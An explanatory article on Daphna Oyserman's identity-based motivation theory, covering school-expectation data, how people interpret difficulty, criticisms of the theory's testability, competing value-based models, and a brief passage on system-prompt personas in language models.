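# Identity-based motivation theory and identity-congruent action

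## The gap between what people hope to become and what they do

Identity-based motivation is a theory in social psychology about how people's ideas of who they are affect what they do. Daphna Oyserman, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, developed it with colleagues, largely through work with schoolchildren from low-income families in American cities. She holds that people prefer to act and make sense of experience in ways that fit the identity on their mind, and that they use this identity to decide what a hard task means. The same difficulty can make a task seem worth the effort or, as Oyserman and Destin (2010) put it, "not for people like me".

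The theory began as an attempt to explain why people can picture a future they want and still do little to bring it about. In the abstract of a talk, Oyserman writes that people usually fail by starting too late, investing too little and giving up too quickly. Oyserman, Smith and Elmore observe in *Identity-Based Motivation* (2014) that people aspire to be healthy but often fall short. Oyserman has studied the problem most in school, where national surveys provide figures on the gap.

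### Expecting a degree and getting one

*Not just any path* (Oyserman, 2013) reviews American evidence that about 80 per cent of eighth graders (aged 13 or 14) expected to go to college, regardless of their marks or whether they were taking college-preparatory courses. One research team followed a whole community's cohort, 74 per cent of whom expected to attend a four-year college. By their late twenties, 43 per cent of those who had expected to attend had finished college. Almost none of the students without that expectation attended at all. Expecting to go to college therefore seems almost necessary for attending, but far from sufficient for finishing.

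Part of the gap may come from the way researchers ask children about their futures. They distinguish aspirations (what children would most like) from expectations (what they would bet money on). Aspirations run 10 to 15 per cent higher, as they should, but the two answers are closely related, and some children expect more schooling than they hope for, which makes little sense. Oyserman suspects, among other reasons, that college is too distant for children to picture the obstacles and that they know which answer adults approve of. Their answers may therefore be weak evidence of their plans.

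Newer data show a gap of about the same size. Cohen, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *High School Longitudinal Study of 2009 (HSLS:09)*, followed a national sample of students who were in ninth grade in 2009. At that time, 59 per cent expected to earn at least a bachelor's degree, as Simone and Christopher (2025) report in *Future Education Expectations of High School Students Decline to the Lowest Level*. By June 2021, about eight years after most of them left high school, 74 per cent had enrolled in postsecondary education. Of those who enrolled, 35 per cent held a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and 7 per cent held a graduate degree. Together they make up about 31 per cent of the whole cohort, roughly half the share that had expected at least a bachelor's degree.

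Students' expectations have fallen, though. Simone and Christopher compare three national surveys and find that the share of students expecting a bachelor's degree or more fell from 72 per cent in 2002 to 59 per cent in 2009 and 44 per cent in 2022. Among students whose parents' education ended with high school, it fell from 60 to 33 per cent over the whole period. The share answering "don't know" rose from 10 to 27 per cent. The 2002 survey covered tenth graders and the later two covered ninth graders, so the first drop is hard to interpret, but the second compares students in the same grade. The surveys Oyserman had gathered supported her 2013 claim that almost all children saw themselves as college-bound, but the 2022 figures do not. The puzzle now concerns the smaller group of students who do expect a degree.

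This gap may also have causes other than motivation. College costs money, and Oyserman reports that children from poor families are twice as likely as others to drop out of high school. She argues that poverty harms children partly by affecting how they see themselves and their future. In one low-income sample of eighth graders that she studied with Destin, 90 per cent expected to attend college, yet only about half described an adult future that required it. The other students spent less time on homework and finished the year with lower marks, even after the researchers allowed for earlier marks. This is a correlation, and some children may have stopped picturing a future that required a degree because school was already going badly in ways their marks didn't show. Still, the finding gives researchers a narrower question to investigate, which is why children who share the expectation of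 attending college differ in how much homework they do.

### Identity, possible identity, salience and congruence

Oyserman uses "identity" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a single piece of content in a person's idea of themselves, so everyone has many identities. *Identity-Based Motivation and the Motivational Consequences of Difficulty* (Oyserman, 2024) gives as examples a trait ("I am a persistent person"), a role ("I am a mother") and a group membership ("I am an American"). The self-concept is the structure that organises them. Identities differ in how central they are and in how certain the person feels of having them.

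A possible identity, or possible self, is a self that a person expects, hopes or fears to become. When children are asked about next year, they tend to give short, concrete answers, such as that they expect to be passing the eighth grade or want to avoid still being in it. Hoped-for and feared selves often occur together. One student whom Oyserman quotes in *Seeing the Destination AND the Path* wanted to be the first in the family to go to college, and did not want "the same path as my father and my mom". Some possible identities are more detailed than others. One student's picture of doing well at school includes setting an alarm and going to class when friends skip it, while another's includes no such steps. *Possible Selves and Academic Outcomes* (Oyserman, Bybee and Terry, 2006) describes earlier work in which students with school-focused possible selves improved their grades over the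 year if they also had strategies of this sort, but not if they had the possible selves alone.

An identity is salient when it is on a person's mind and seems relevant to the situation. A woman who is a nurse, a mother and a keen runner does not think of herself as all three at once, and a phone call from her son's school will make her think of herself as a mother. If running crosses her mind during a budget meeting, Oyserman would not expect it to change how she behaves, because it has no bearing on anything she could do there.

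An action is identity-congruent when it feels like something that "I" or "people like me" do, whether or not people in the group actually do it. In an example from Oyserman and colleagues, a student who wants good marks may hesitate to ask a teacher for help because she wonders whether asking is "just a 'White' thing to do". What feels congruent can vary a good deal even under one label. In *Identity-Based Motivation*, Oyserman (2015) gives the example of being "cool", which goes with drinking and not caring about schoolwork in one crowd and with volunteering or writing free software in another.

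### When thinking feels hard

Thinking comes with a feeling of how easy or hard it is, which psychologists call a metacognitive experience (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). Metacognitive difficulty is the feeling that thinking is hard. The idea that the self involves both content and feeling goes back to William James in 1890. Norbert Schwarz and other social psychologists later showed that people treat the feeling as information. They usually assume that things that are hard to bring to mind are less likely to be true. This is often sensible, since someone who struggles to recall a single time they enjoyed a party may not enjoy parties.

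People notice difficulty far more readily than they notice its cause. A tired student and a student with a badly written worksheet may both feel they are struggling, and either may conclude something about herself. An experiment in *Identity-Based Motivation and Health* (Oyserman, Fryberg and Yoder, 2007) shows how this can happen. The researchers had found that American Indian, Hispanic and African American students at Stanford rated healthy habits as more common among White middle-class Americans than in their own group. They then asked American Indian adults to list either many or only a few ways in which their group resembles White middle-class Americans. They set the two numbers one standard deviation above and below the average from a pilot group, so that the long list was hard to complete and the short one was easy.

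People who had struggled to find resemblances to those they considered healthy were afterwards less certain that healthy behaviour was part of who they were. They also had less faith in health-promoting actions and were more fatalistic about their health. The difficulty of the search seems to have mattered more than its content, since spending longer looking for resemblances to healthy people might have been expected to have the opposite effect. These findings concern beliefs about health, which may not lead to changed habits.

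A student may find it hard to imagine herself as a college graduate, or hard to do the algebra that leads there, and she can interpret either difficulty in several ways. She may take it as a sign that her odds are low and she should turn to something else, which Oyserman calls difficulty-as-impossibility. She may instead take it as a sign that the task matters and deserves effort, which is difficulty-as-importance. She may also fail to recognize the feeling as difficulty. Oyserman points to research in which students who did poorly on demanding tests reported being bored, and suggests that they had mislabelled their difficulty as boredom. That is a guess, and some of them may simply have been bored.

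### From possible selves to a theory

The work began with what people hope for. In 1986, Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius introduced the term possible selves for what people could become, would like to become or are afraid of becoming. Oyserman and Markus (1990) applied it to delinquency among adolescents. A conventional measure of self-esteem, or how people feel about themselves now, did not predict how delinquent an adolescent was. The future selves that the adolescents described predicted it better, particularly when a hope and a fear concerned the same part of life, such as hoping to pass the year and fearing being held back.

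If possible selves matter, one might help children form better ones. Oyserman and her colleagues started an after-school programme for this purpose, School-to-Jobs, as part of research in the Detroit area in the mid-1990s. The programme consisted of nine weekly sessions for African American students in their last year of middle school. *A possible selves intervention to enhance school involvement* (Oyserman, Terry and Bybee, 2002) compared 62 students who took part with 146 who did not. The programme has since been much revised and is now called Pathways-to-Success.

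By 2006, Oyserman and colleagues were "puzzled by the gap" between the academic selves that low-income and minority teenagers described and the results they achieved. Most of these students already had a school-focused possible self, so giving them one could hardly be enough. The researchers proposed that such a self fails to sustain effort when it clashes with other parts of the student's identity, or when the student takes the difficulty of working towards it as evidence that the goal was never realistic. Both ideas became part of identity-based motivation theory.

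Oyserman gave the first full statement of the theory a year later in a handbook chapter, *Social Identity and Self Regulation* (2007). She argued that existing accounts of culture and of group membership had never set out to explain, step by step, how a social identity affects the way people steer their own behaviour, and she meant her model to do so. The health studies with Fryberg and Yoder appeared the same year. In the 2024 restatement, Oyserman sets out three linked components: readiness to act in line with the identity on one's mind, readiness to interpret experience in line with it, and the construction of that identity in the situation. She also adds a way to read difficulty that applies to hardship people cannot choose to drop. When life as a whole feels hard to think about, they may conclude that the hardship is improving their character.

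### Language models, system prompts and personas

Software developers now routinely tell language models who they are, which raises the question of whether the concepts Oyserman devised for people also apply to these programs. A language model is a program, in practice a very large neural network, that computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is in a given text. Developers train it first on enormous quantities of writing and then further, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. To reply, the software repeatedly picks a next piece according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. A system prompt is text that an application's developer places ahead of the user's messages, and it affects the probabilities of everything that follows. It often begins with a sentence such as "You are a patient maths tutor," which gives the model a persona, meaning a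 character or role that someone tells or trains a model to take on. In the theory's terms, this sentence is an identity cue, meaning anything in a situation or a prompt that makes an identity prominent, although whether the model has an identity is a separate question.

### Where people disagree

Oyserman accepts that most people feel they know who they are and stay the same from week to week, but doubts that this feeling is accurate, because people can find memories to support almost any description of themselves. A critic could reply that a passing cue changes only which facts about themselves people mention first, not their lasting commitments. That reply seems weak if a small change in the situation alters what people do for longer than a few minutes.

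A similar dispute concerns difficulty. Oyserman claims that interpreting difficulty as a sign of importance makes students work harder. But students who usually succeed have good reason to expect that struggling will lead to success, so their success may come before the interpretation. Her own theory allows influence in both directions, so resolving the dispute requires experiments that change how students interpret difficulty, rather than correlations between their interpretations and their marks.

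Oyserman's group reports better marks from its school programme in both Detroit and Chicago, but these trials do not settle whether the theory is correct. The people who ran them also designed the programme, and its dozen classroom activities can raise marks for reasons unrelated to the theory. The laboratory work is not fully independent either. Oyserman noted in 2015 that she and her students had produced much of the research on the model because it was relatively new.

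For language models, there is a more basic disagreement about whether the theory is needed at all. A model prompted to act as a tutor will sound like one, and its training text contains enough tutors to explain that without a theory of motivation. The theory would be useful only if an identity cue also changed behavior that imitation does not obviously explain, such as how long a model persists with a hard problem before giving up.

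## The theory as Daphna Oyserman states it

Oyserman calls the theory's three components action-readiness (acting in line with the identity on one's mind), procedural-readiness (interpreting experience in line with it) and dynamic construction (forming that identity in the situation). The labels have changed over the years. In 2010 Oyserman and Destin listed the interpretation of difficulty as a separate component, but in the 2024 statement it is the main part of procedural-readiness.

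### Dynamic construction

Most people assume that they carry a fixed set of identities and that a situation reminds them of one or another. Oyserman accepts the reminding, but she thinks the situation also supplies some of what the identity means. She breaks this claim into three postulates:

1. People keep many identities in memory and automatically combine them with whatever the situation offers, which creates an identity on the spot.
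2. Only the identities that are on a person's mind and seem relevant to the situation affect judgment.
3. An identity comes to mind more readily the more often, and the more recently, the person has had it in mind.

Oyserman and Destin imagine an eight-year-old boy at a bus stop who is a good speller. If the boys stand together, away from the girls, he will think of himself as a boy. If the poor spellers crowd around anyone who can help with their spelling homework, he will think of himself as a speller. If the poor spellers ask only children of their own sex, both identities are relevant. The boy has the same memories and abilities each time, and only the other children's behaviour differs.

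The postulate about frequency favors broad identities, which come to mind in more situations. Gender and race come up in almost every setting, while being a child who takes the bus rarely comes up away from the bus. Being college-bound is also fairly narrow, since few everyday situations bring it to mind. Oyserman and Destin infer that a child will act on her college-bound identity more often if she links it to a broad one, because a situation that brings up one can then bring up the other.

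A situation can change an identity's content, how certain people feel that they have it or could have it, and how relevant it seems. In *Identity-based motivation and consumer behavior*, Oyserman (2009) illustrates the change in content with two advertisements that both present a "cool" identity. The one for United Way, a charity, shows people of different ages and professions who end up together in matching T-shirts. The one for a Calvin Klein fragrance shows models who each look good on their own, while a song celebrates billions of separate "me's". A viewer who wants to be cool would give money after the first and buy perfume after the second. A hoped-for identity, such as getting good marks, seems relevant where success looks likely, and a feared one, such as failing, seems relevant where failure looks likely, so feared identities can motivate people too.

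Psychologists had long held that situations affect which identities come to mind, and Oyserman, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *An Identity-Based Motivation Framework for Self-Regulation*, call the evidence for this robust. They say only their theory claims that situations also shape an identity's content, and they describe the evidence for that claim as emerging. In 2015, Oyserman wrote that researchers did not yet know how much of an identity people retrieve from memory and how much they build in the moment.

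### Why a changeable self feels stable

Identities feel fixed even though they change easily. According to Oyserman and colleagues, this is because people have memories to match almost any identity. Whichever one a situation brings up comes to mind easily, so people assume it was there all along.

Behaviour can also look consistent because people's surroundings are consistent. A girl who sits in the same classroom with the same friends every day will probably think of the same identity each day and give it the same meaning. On this account, poverty or race can have lasting effects by making one situation after another feel the same.

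The paper calls the stability of identity "a useful illusion" and its flexibility a design feature. A person who thinks she knows who she is can choose quickly, and she has a reason to work for her future self because she believes she knows what that self will want. A student would have little reason to spend tonight on algebra for a future self whose values she could not guess. But a rigid identity would serve her badly, because the same identity calls for different things in different situations. Being smart may mean solving problems fast when she is working alone and being a helpful colleague when she is working with others. On this view, people use the self to decide what things mean in every situation.

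This explains why such an arrangement would be helpful, but it does not show that people have it, because a self that was actually stable would also feel stable and support long-term plans. The flexibility also has a drawback. Oyserman, Elmore and Smith (2012), in *Self, Self-Concept, and Identity*, predict that people who try to change themselves will often fail, because they will follow whichever identities and actions come most easily to mind. For example, a man who decides to become a runner may keep watching television after dinner because years of doing so make it come to mind more easily than running.

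### Action-readiness

The identity on a person's mind makes some actions feel natural and others awkward, and some never occur to them at all. Oyserman and Destin describe a middle-aged White man who notices while shaving that his hair is going grey and he has dark circles under his eyes. A woman in his place could colour her hair and put on make-up. He may not think of doing either, or he may worry about what people would say. The example is useful because the theory applies to everyone, while most research on identity and missed opportunities concerns women and minorities.

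What a man is ready to do depends on what being a man means in the situation and on whether the situation offers anything relevant to do, rather than on a list of traits to act out. Oyserman argues that self-destructive behaviour can feel as identity-congruent as self-constructive behaviour, so people may do things that they know will harm them. Theories of group membership that assume people see their own group and its actions in a good light have more trouble explaining a teenager who smokes because his friends do.

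Oyserman does not think people need to be aware of any of this. They may feel only that an action is right or wrong for them. Oyserman and colleagues also argue that some apparent failures of self-control are failures to predict which goals will seem relevant in another place. A dieter who takes three helpings at his mother's table may not have lost control. He may have failed to predict that he would think of himself there as a son, and feel that a good son finishes what his mother cooks.

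### Procedural-readiness and the meaning of difficulty

Procedural-readiness covers more than difficulty. Oyserman and Destin hold that people with a personal identity in mind, such as being clever, tend to pick out the main point and ignore the background, while people with a social identity in mind, such as being a daughter, tend to look for connections. But the theory's most distinctive claims about motivation concern difficulty. Oyserman notes that people expect behaviour that fits them to feel easy, although worthwhile behaviour is often hard. When a task that should suit them feels hard, they have to explain why.

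How people explain a struggle depends partly on the question they are asking. If a student wonders "Is this important to me?", she may take her struggle as evidence that it is, since otherwise she would not be working so hard. If she wonders "Is this the real me?", she may take the same struggle as evidence that it is not, because people commonly treat ease as a sign that something is true or genuine.

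People interpret ease as well as difficulty. In *Assessing Interpretations of Experienced Ease and Difficulty as Motivational Constructs*, Fisher and Oyserman (2017) distinguish four interpretations, depending on whether a task feels easy or hard and whether the person takes that as a sign of their odds of success or of the task's value.

| | Conclusion about the odds | Conclusion about the value |
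|---|---|---|
| **The task feels easy** | Possibility: "I can do this" (encourages effort) | Triviality: "this is beneath me" (discourages effort) |
| **The task feels hard** | Impossibility: "this is not for me" (discourages effort) | Importance: "this matters to me" (encourages effort) |

A person can believe in both difficulty-as-importance and difficulty-as-impossibility, or in neither, because importance concerns value and impossibility concerns odds. A runner who can barely manage ten miles may think that finishing a marathon matters a great deal to her and also that she never will. Someone struggling with a badly written tax form may conclude nothing about value or odds. Oyserman reports that people's scores on the two scales are uncorrelated, as this account requires. On average, people agree that difficulty can signal importance and doubt that it signals impossibility.

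Although Americans mostly reject the impossibility statements, they associate difficulty with impossibility more readily than with importance. Oyserman and colleagues point out that because the two readings are independent, teaching people to read difficulty as importance will not make them immune to cues that it means impossibility. A student who learns in one classroom that hard work is worthwhile may still give up in another.

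### Hard lives

Oyserman adds difficulty-as-improvement, the belief that suffering builds character, to cover hardship that people cannot escape, such as a chronic illness or a childhood in poverty. One item on the scale that measures it reads "Your journey through life cannot be complete without adversity, hardship, and overcoming suffering." People who think this way see themselves as potentially virtuous and come to prefer doing things the hard way, even in parts of life unrelated to the hardship.

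People's preference for effortful or easy means varies with how they interpret difficulty. In studies of undergraduates' goals for health, fitness and schoolwork, those who scored higher on difficulty-as-improvement preferred more effortful means and thought easy ones unlikely to work. Those who scored higher on difficulty-as-impossibility preferred less effort, while those who scored higher on difficulty-as-importance had no preference. These are correlations, so they do not show that the belief produces the preference.

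Oyserman suggests that a preference for effort might be useful because effort may be a rough guide to what works, and because other people may trust someone who chooses the harder option. She adds that the studies tested neither idea. The preference could also waste a lot of time, for example when a student rejects an efficient way of revising because it feels too easy.

### Why no reading is better in itself

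Oyserman states that the theory does not predict that any reading of difficulty is better, though many teachers would encourage the importance reading. A person who reads difficulty as impossibility focuses on what she would lose by carrying on, such as time for something else, while a person who reads it as importance focuses on what she would lose by giving up, such as the effort she has already made. Either person may be mistaken. Someone who has failed organic chemistry three times may do better to change course, and advice to try harder could lead her to lose another year.

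Interpreting difficulty as a sign of impossibility may also reflect a person's real circumstances. Aelenei, Lewis and Oyserman (2016) propose that people who lack choice and control are more likely to interpret difficulty this way. Someone whose efforts have seldom changed anything may be right that the odds are low. The theory has no method for telling when such an estimate is right, because it concerns what people conclude from a feeling of difficulty, whatever its cause.

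Oyserman has not always used such neutral language. Fisher and Oyserman call the readings that increase motivation productive and those that reduce it unproductive. The two positions are compatible if "productive" refers only to motivation and not to whether the goal is worth pursuing. That difference is easy to overlook in school, where almost everyone agrees that a thirteen-year-old should keep trying at maths, but harder when an adult is choosing between careers.

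### How identity, interpretation and action affect one another

The situation influences identity, which influences what a person concludes and does. Oyserman claims that the influence also runs the other way. A student who feels sure that she will go to college is more likely to see hard homework as important, and seeing it that way makes her surer that she will go. Doing the homework affects both beliefs, since people partly infer who they are from what they do. Oyserman and colleagues picture the three components as networks of linked knowledge, so bringing one to mind tends to bring up the others.

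A loop like this could turn a small push into a large change, and Oyserman and Destin write of "small interventions with big effects". The size of the effect depends on how much of the change carries over from each cycle to the next, and Oyserman gives no figure for that. If half carried over each time, the effect of the original push would eventually double (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If a tenth carried over, the loop would add only about 11 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a downward push, such as a humiliating mark.

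Dynamic construction also creates a difficulty for the loop. If identity is so sensitive to the situation, a cue should lose its effect when the student walks into another room. It could have lasting effects only if it changed something that stayed with her, such as her marks, her study habits or what her teachers expect. A five-minute experiment and a year-long school trial therefore test rather different parts of the theory.

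### When identity should matter most

Oyserman holds that struggling with an action makes it seem more important if it already feels identity-congruent, and more pointless and more clearly "not for people like me" if it feels identity-incongruent. The theory's central prediction is therefore that identity matters most when a task feels hard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that students who see maths as something people like them do spend 20 minutes on an easy worksheet, and other students spend 15. On a hard worksheet, the theory might predict 40 minutes for the first group and 5 for the second, widening the gap from 5 minutes to 35. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. If identity gave students an extra five minutes on any worksheet, there would be no interaction and no need for a theory about the meaning of difficulty.

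In these numbers, difficulty makes one group work longer and the other give up sooner. In a weaker version, both groups would work less on the hard worksheet, but the students who see maths as theirs would cut back less. That would still be an interaction, but it would suggest that identity only softens the discouraging effect of difficulty, whereas Oyserman claims that identity can reverse it.

The way people interpret ease complicates this prediction. Oyserman and colleagues say that people who are unsure whether a task fits them may dismiss an easy one as trivial. If that happened often, identity would create a large gap on easy worksheets too, and the interaction would shrink. The prediction still holds if easy tasks take so little effort that people finish them even when they think they're trivial. This seems reasonable for a short worksheet but less so for months of easy, boring homework.

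One early result roughly fits the theory, though it concerns beliefs rather than effort. Fisher and Oyserman report that in the 2007 health research, a difficult question lowered people's faith in healthy habits only if they believed their own group did not practise them.

### One student, two lessons

Oyserman and Destin describe an eighth-grade girl whose parents are from Mexico. She hates school and used to want to play the violin. This year she expects to get As and be popular. She wants to become a doctor and is afraid of ending up poor. In a maths lesson she stops understanding the teacher.

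Suppose the teacher has just handed back a test on which she did well, so she is thinking of herself as someone who gets As. In this classroom, getting As means being able to do the problems on the board. Because she is trying to follow them, she notices that she is lost. This bothers her, and she takes being bothered as a sign that maths matters. She copies the problems into her notebook and stays after class to show the teacher where she got stuck. If this helps, she has spent part of the afternoon behaving like a student who gets As, so she feels surer of being one. The next time a lesson is hard, she is more likely to interpret the difficulty the same way.

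Now suppose a friend has just whispered to her about a party, so she is thinking of herself as popular. She may never notice that she is lost, because she is watching her classmates pass notes. If she does notice, she may not think of staying behind when the bell rings and her friends leave. If she does think of it but it feels like something only nerds do, she will take her confusion as evidence that maths isn't for her. In each case she leaves with her friends. The next lesson builds on the one she missed, so it is harder still. After some weeks she may decide that she is not a maths person, and by then her marks will seem to confirm it.

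A student can miss a lesson because her attention is elsewhere, without drawing any conclusion from difficulty. An experiment that changes how students interpret difficulty would not help a student who hasn't noticed any.

The two identities don't have to conflict. Her friends might admire good marks, or she might see doing well at school as part of being a Mexican American girl, in which case being reminded of her background would also remind her of school. Oyserman and Destin say she will keep working only if her goals for school come to mind, those goals feel congruent with the other identities that matter to her, and she reads difficulty as a sign that school is important. They argue that these conditions are rarer in poor, segregated neighbourhoods, where children meet few college graduates who seem like them.

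### What would count against the theory

Oyserman has never claimed that identity always predicts behaviour. Her answer to whether people prefer products linked to their identities is "it depends". Smith and Oyserman (2015) call the link between identity and behaviour "often opaque". This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory predicts that its own effects will be hard to see.

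If a researcher reminds students that they are future graduates and the students then study no more than anyone else, a defender of the theory can explain the result in several ways. Perhaps the identity did not come to mind, or being a graduate meant something other than studying that evening. Perhaps the students had no chance to study, or the work felt hard and they decided that a degree was out of reach. Any of these could be correct, but if a defender can choose among them after seeing the result, no result can count against the theory.

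The same problem affects the explanations of consistency and congruence. If people behave alike in two situations, one can say that the situations felt the same to them, and if they behave differently, that the situations felt different. Likewise, if the only evidence that a task felt identity-incongruent is that the student gave up, the claim that students give up on incongruent tasks is true by definition.

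Oyserman cites advertising studies in which Latinos preferred brands with a Latino spokesperson if they lived in a town where Latinos were a minority, but not if Latinos were the majority. She explains that ethnicity is more salient to people when it makes them distinctive. This is sensible, but she also holds that identities come to mind more readily the more often people have had them in mind, and a large Latino community might provide more reminders. That postulate could have explained the opposite result, a preference only in the majority town.

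Oyserman and Horowitz (2022), in *Future Self to Current Action*, use the three components to make sense of conflicting findings about whether future selves affect behaviour. This is a legitimate use of a theory, but a theory with enough adjustable parts can reconcile almost any findings. Reed, Forehand and colleagues (2012) make a related criticism of the wider field in *Identity-based consumer behavior*, writing that researchers lack a consistent definition of identity and agreed principles about what drives behaviour based on it. Oyserman does define her terms, but a definition alone does not tell a researcher which identity was on someone's mind at a given moment.

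Oyserman and Destin have a good reply, which is that their model puts its claims in a form that experimenters can manipulate. If researchers commit themselves in advance, several findings would count against it:

- For action-readiness, Oyserman says when an appeal to identity should work: it reminds people of the identity, makes clear what the identity means here, and limits the choices to relevant ones. If an appeal did all this and people still chose as before, she would be wrong.
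- For dynamic construction, a cue might change which identities people mention first while leaving their content and certainty as they were. The older idea that situations only remind people of who they are would then be enough.
- For the central prediction, difficulty might reduce effort by the same amount whether or not a task felt identity-congruent. If it did so repeatedly, in studies large enough to detect a difference, the part of the theory about difficulty would fail.
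- For the loop, researchers might get students to behave differently for months and find that their identities had not changed.

These tests require measurements that the early studies lacked. Fisher and Oyserman concede that when researchers made a task feel hard and observed the effects, they had to guess how people had interpreted the difficulty, without being able to check. Their scales were meant to help with this. If researchers record which identity is on a student's mind, how well the task fits it and how she interprets difficulty, all before measuring her effort, it becomes much harder to explain away a failed prediction. However, asking these questions may affect the result, because Oyserman and colleagues also hold that drawing people's attention to a situation's influence can change how they respond to it.

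## Other explanations of the same behaviour

Luis, an imaginary fourteen-year-old, has twelve algebra problems for homework. He solves three, gets stuck on the fourth for ten minutes and shuts his notebook. He tells his mother that algebra isn't for people like him. Oyserman would say that algebra did not feel identity-congruent to Luis, so he took the difficulty as a sign to turn to something else. Other researchers could explain both why he stopped and what he told his mother without assuming that his identity affected how he interpreted the difficulty.

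### The odds of success and what success is worth

In the classic form of expectancy-value theory, people multiply their chance of success (the expectancy) by what success would be worth to them (the value). On this account, getting stuck lowered Luis's estimate of his chances. He expressed that low estimate as "not for people like me", and he stopped because the expected benefit no longer justified the effort.

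An early version of the theory explains why difficulty can make people work harder. The psychologist John Atkinson assumed that people value a success more when it is less likely. He set the value of a success with probability P at 1 − P, so motivation varies with P × (1 − P). This product is 0.09 for a task the person almost always manages (P = 0.9), 0.25 for an even chance, and 0.09 again for a nearly hopeless task (P = 0.1). Making a very easy task harder should therefore increase effort, whatever the person's identity.

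Jacquelynne Eccles, an educational psychologist, and a colleague objected that Atkinson's formula gave value no role of its own, because the odds of success determined it. *Expectancy–Value Theory of Achievement Motivation* (Wigfield and Eccles, 2000) describes the model that she and others developed instead, in which value is separate from the odds and has several components. Intrinsic value is how much a person enjoys the task, utility value is how useful it is for their goals, and cost is what they must give up to do it. Attainment value is how central the task is to their identity.

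Attainment value makes this theory a much stronger rival, because it includes identity in the value a person places on a task. Luis's remark could mean that he expects to fail, that being good at algebra is not part of who he wants to be, or both. Oyserman also cannot distinguish her theory merely by pointing to the influence of situations, because *From Expectancy-Value Theory to Situated Expectancy Value-Theory* (2020) renamed the rival model to stress that expectancies and values depend on a person's situation and culture.

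An example with invented numbers shows how much the theory can explain. Suppose a student keeps working as long as the odds of success multiplied by the worth of the task exceed the effort it takes. Luis values doing the algebra at 10, and a classmate who wants to be an engineer values it at 20. Both students have the same odds of success and need the same effort.

| Odds × worth − cost | Easy sheet (odds 0.9, cost 1) | Hard sheet (odds 0.3, cost 4) |
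|---|---|---|
| **Luis (worth 10)** | 8 | −1 |
| **Classmate (worth 20)** | 17 | 2 |

Both students finish the easy sheet, but only the classmate finishes the hard one. Identity has changed what they do only where the work is hard, although both students conclude from the difficulty only that their odds are lower. This is close to the central prediction of Oyserman's theory, so finding that identity matters most on hard tasks would not by itself favour her explanation over this one.

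Researchers could test identity-based motivation theory against expectancy-value theory by asking students how much algebra matters to them before and after they struggle with it. Oyserman predicts that struggling will make algebra matter more to students who feel that algebra is for them. Expectancy-value theory gives no particular reason to expect this.

The theories also disagree about how the odds and the worth combine. If the odds on the hard sheet had fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, Luis's total would have dropped by 3 points and his classmate's by 6, because multiplication makes the odds matter more to people who care more. Oyserman and Lewis hold the opposite view, that the odds "essentially matter less if something is important". A researcher who only recorded whether students stopped would probably miss this disagreement, because the classmate carries on whether the odds are 0.6 or 0.3.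 A graded measure would be better, such as how much money a student would want to put the work away.

### Identity as one value among several

Elliot Berkman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, developed a model with two colleagues that puts identity into a single calculation along with everything else a person wants. Berkman, Livingston and Kahn (2017), in *Finding the “self” in self-regulation*, call it the identity-value model. People's core values and the groups they belong to have positive value for them, so an option that fits these gains value too. Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, write the calculation behind such choices as a weighted sum:

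subjective value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Each *a* is the amount of some attribute that an option has, such as pleasure, effort, other people's approval or consistency with how the person sees herself. Each *w* is the weight she gives that attribute at the time. The brain gradually adds up the evidence for each option, with some random error, until the total for one option reaches a threshold and she acts on it.

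O'Leary, Uusberg and Gross (2017), in *Identity and Self-Control*, illustrate the model with a hungry man in a shop who is choosing between chips and carrots. He chooses the chips because taste matters most to him at that moment. If something reminds him that he wants to be a healthy person, that identity adds value to the carrots, and he may choose them instead. Berkman and his co-authors argue that people need no special faculty of willpower to make the healthier choice, because self-control is an ordinary choice in which the person picks the long-term option.

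Suppose a better mark is worth 6 points to Luis and the effort subtracts 4, so carrying on is worth 2. His phone is worth 3, so he picks it up. If his teacher had reminded him that day that he once wanted to build bridges, carrying on might have gained 4 points for fitting that identity, and he would have kept working. This explanation doesn't require getting stuck to have meant anything to him beyond being unpleasant.

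In this model, any other reward worth 4 points, such as money from Luis's mother, would have worked just as well. But in Oyserman's account, an identity would also change what Luis concluded from being stuck. An offer of money might get him through the fourth problem, but it would give him no new reason to see difficulty with the fifth as a sign that algebra matters.

The model also allows for chance. Luis might finish his homework on Monday and give up on Tuesday because of random variation in how his brain added up the same values. Oyserman would look for something that had changed between the two evenings.

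Time pressure could provide another test. O'Leary and colleagues note that, under the model, people often weigh immediate concerns such as taste more automatically than long-term ones such as health. An identity tied to a distant goal should then influence quick choices less than slow ones. Oyserman's theory gives no obvious reason to expect this, since she holds that an identity already on someone's mind can guide action without deliberation.

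The clearest contrast seems to be over effort, which Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues treat mainly as a cost. They suggest that people may also take effort as a sign that errors are likely, or that they could be doing something more valuable. Both interpretations resemble difficulty-as-impossibility, and the paper has no counterpart to difficulty-as-importance. A value model could include one, however. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) propose that people weigh the benefits of effort as well as its costs, and that the balance varies with the person and the situation. With that addition, a value model can explain why difficulty leads someone to work harder.

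### The 2017 exchange about stability

Berkman, Livingston and Kahn published their model with commentaries from other researchers, including Oyserman's group. They had defined identity as "a relatively stable mental representation of the self", and much of the model's appeal came from this stability, because a stable source of value could help a person resist temptation across situations. Oyserman and colleagues objected to the assumption of stability, arguing that the evidence for it comes mainly from correlational studies that measure whether people agree with a fixed set of statements about themselves at different times.

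In their reply, *The Identity-Value Model of Self-Regulation* (2017), Berkman and his co-authors conceded that large changes in identity could make it a less consistent influence on self-control. They still held that core values and long-term goals are stable because they are abstract, and that the same cue affects people differently because their lasting values differ. They added that people choose many of their situations. A student who joins the robotics club, for example, has chosen a setting where he will keep thinking of himself as an engineer.

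That last argument fits Oyserman's explanation of why behaviour looks consistent, although it works better for adults than for children, who rarely choose their school or neighbourhood. The two models became even more alike when Berkman and his co-authors said that an option's value depends on which parts of the self are active when a person chooses, whether those parts are always accessible or have just been prompted by a cue. A finding that students work harder after being reminded of an identity therefore supports both models.

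The two theories can still be tested differently. Berkman and colleagues expect identity to affect self-control by changing subjective value. If a cue made Luis persist while his ratings of algebra and his phone stayed the same, that would count against their account. If the cue made him value algebra more but did not change how he interpreted getting stuck, the part of Oyserman's theory about difficulty would not be needed to explain his case.

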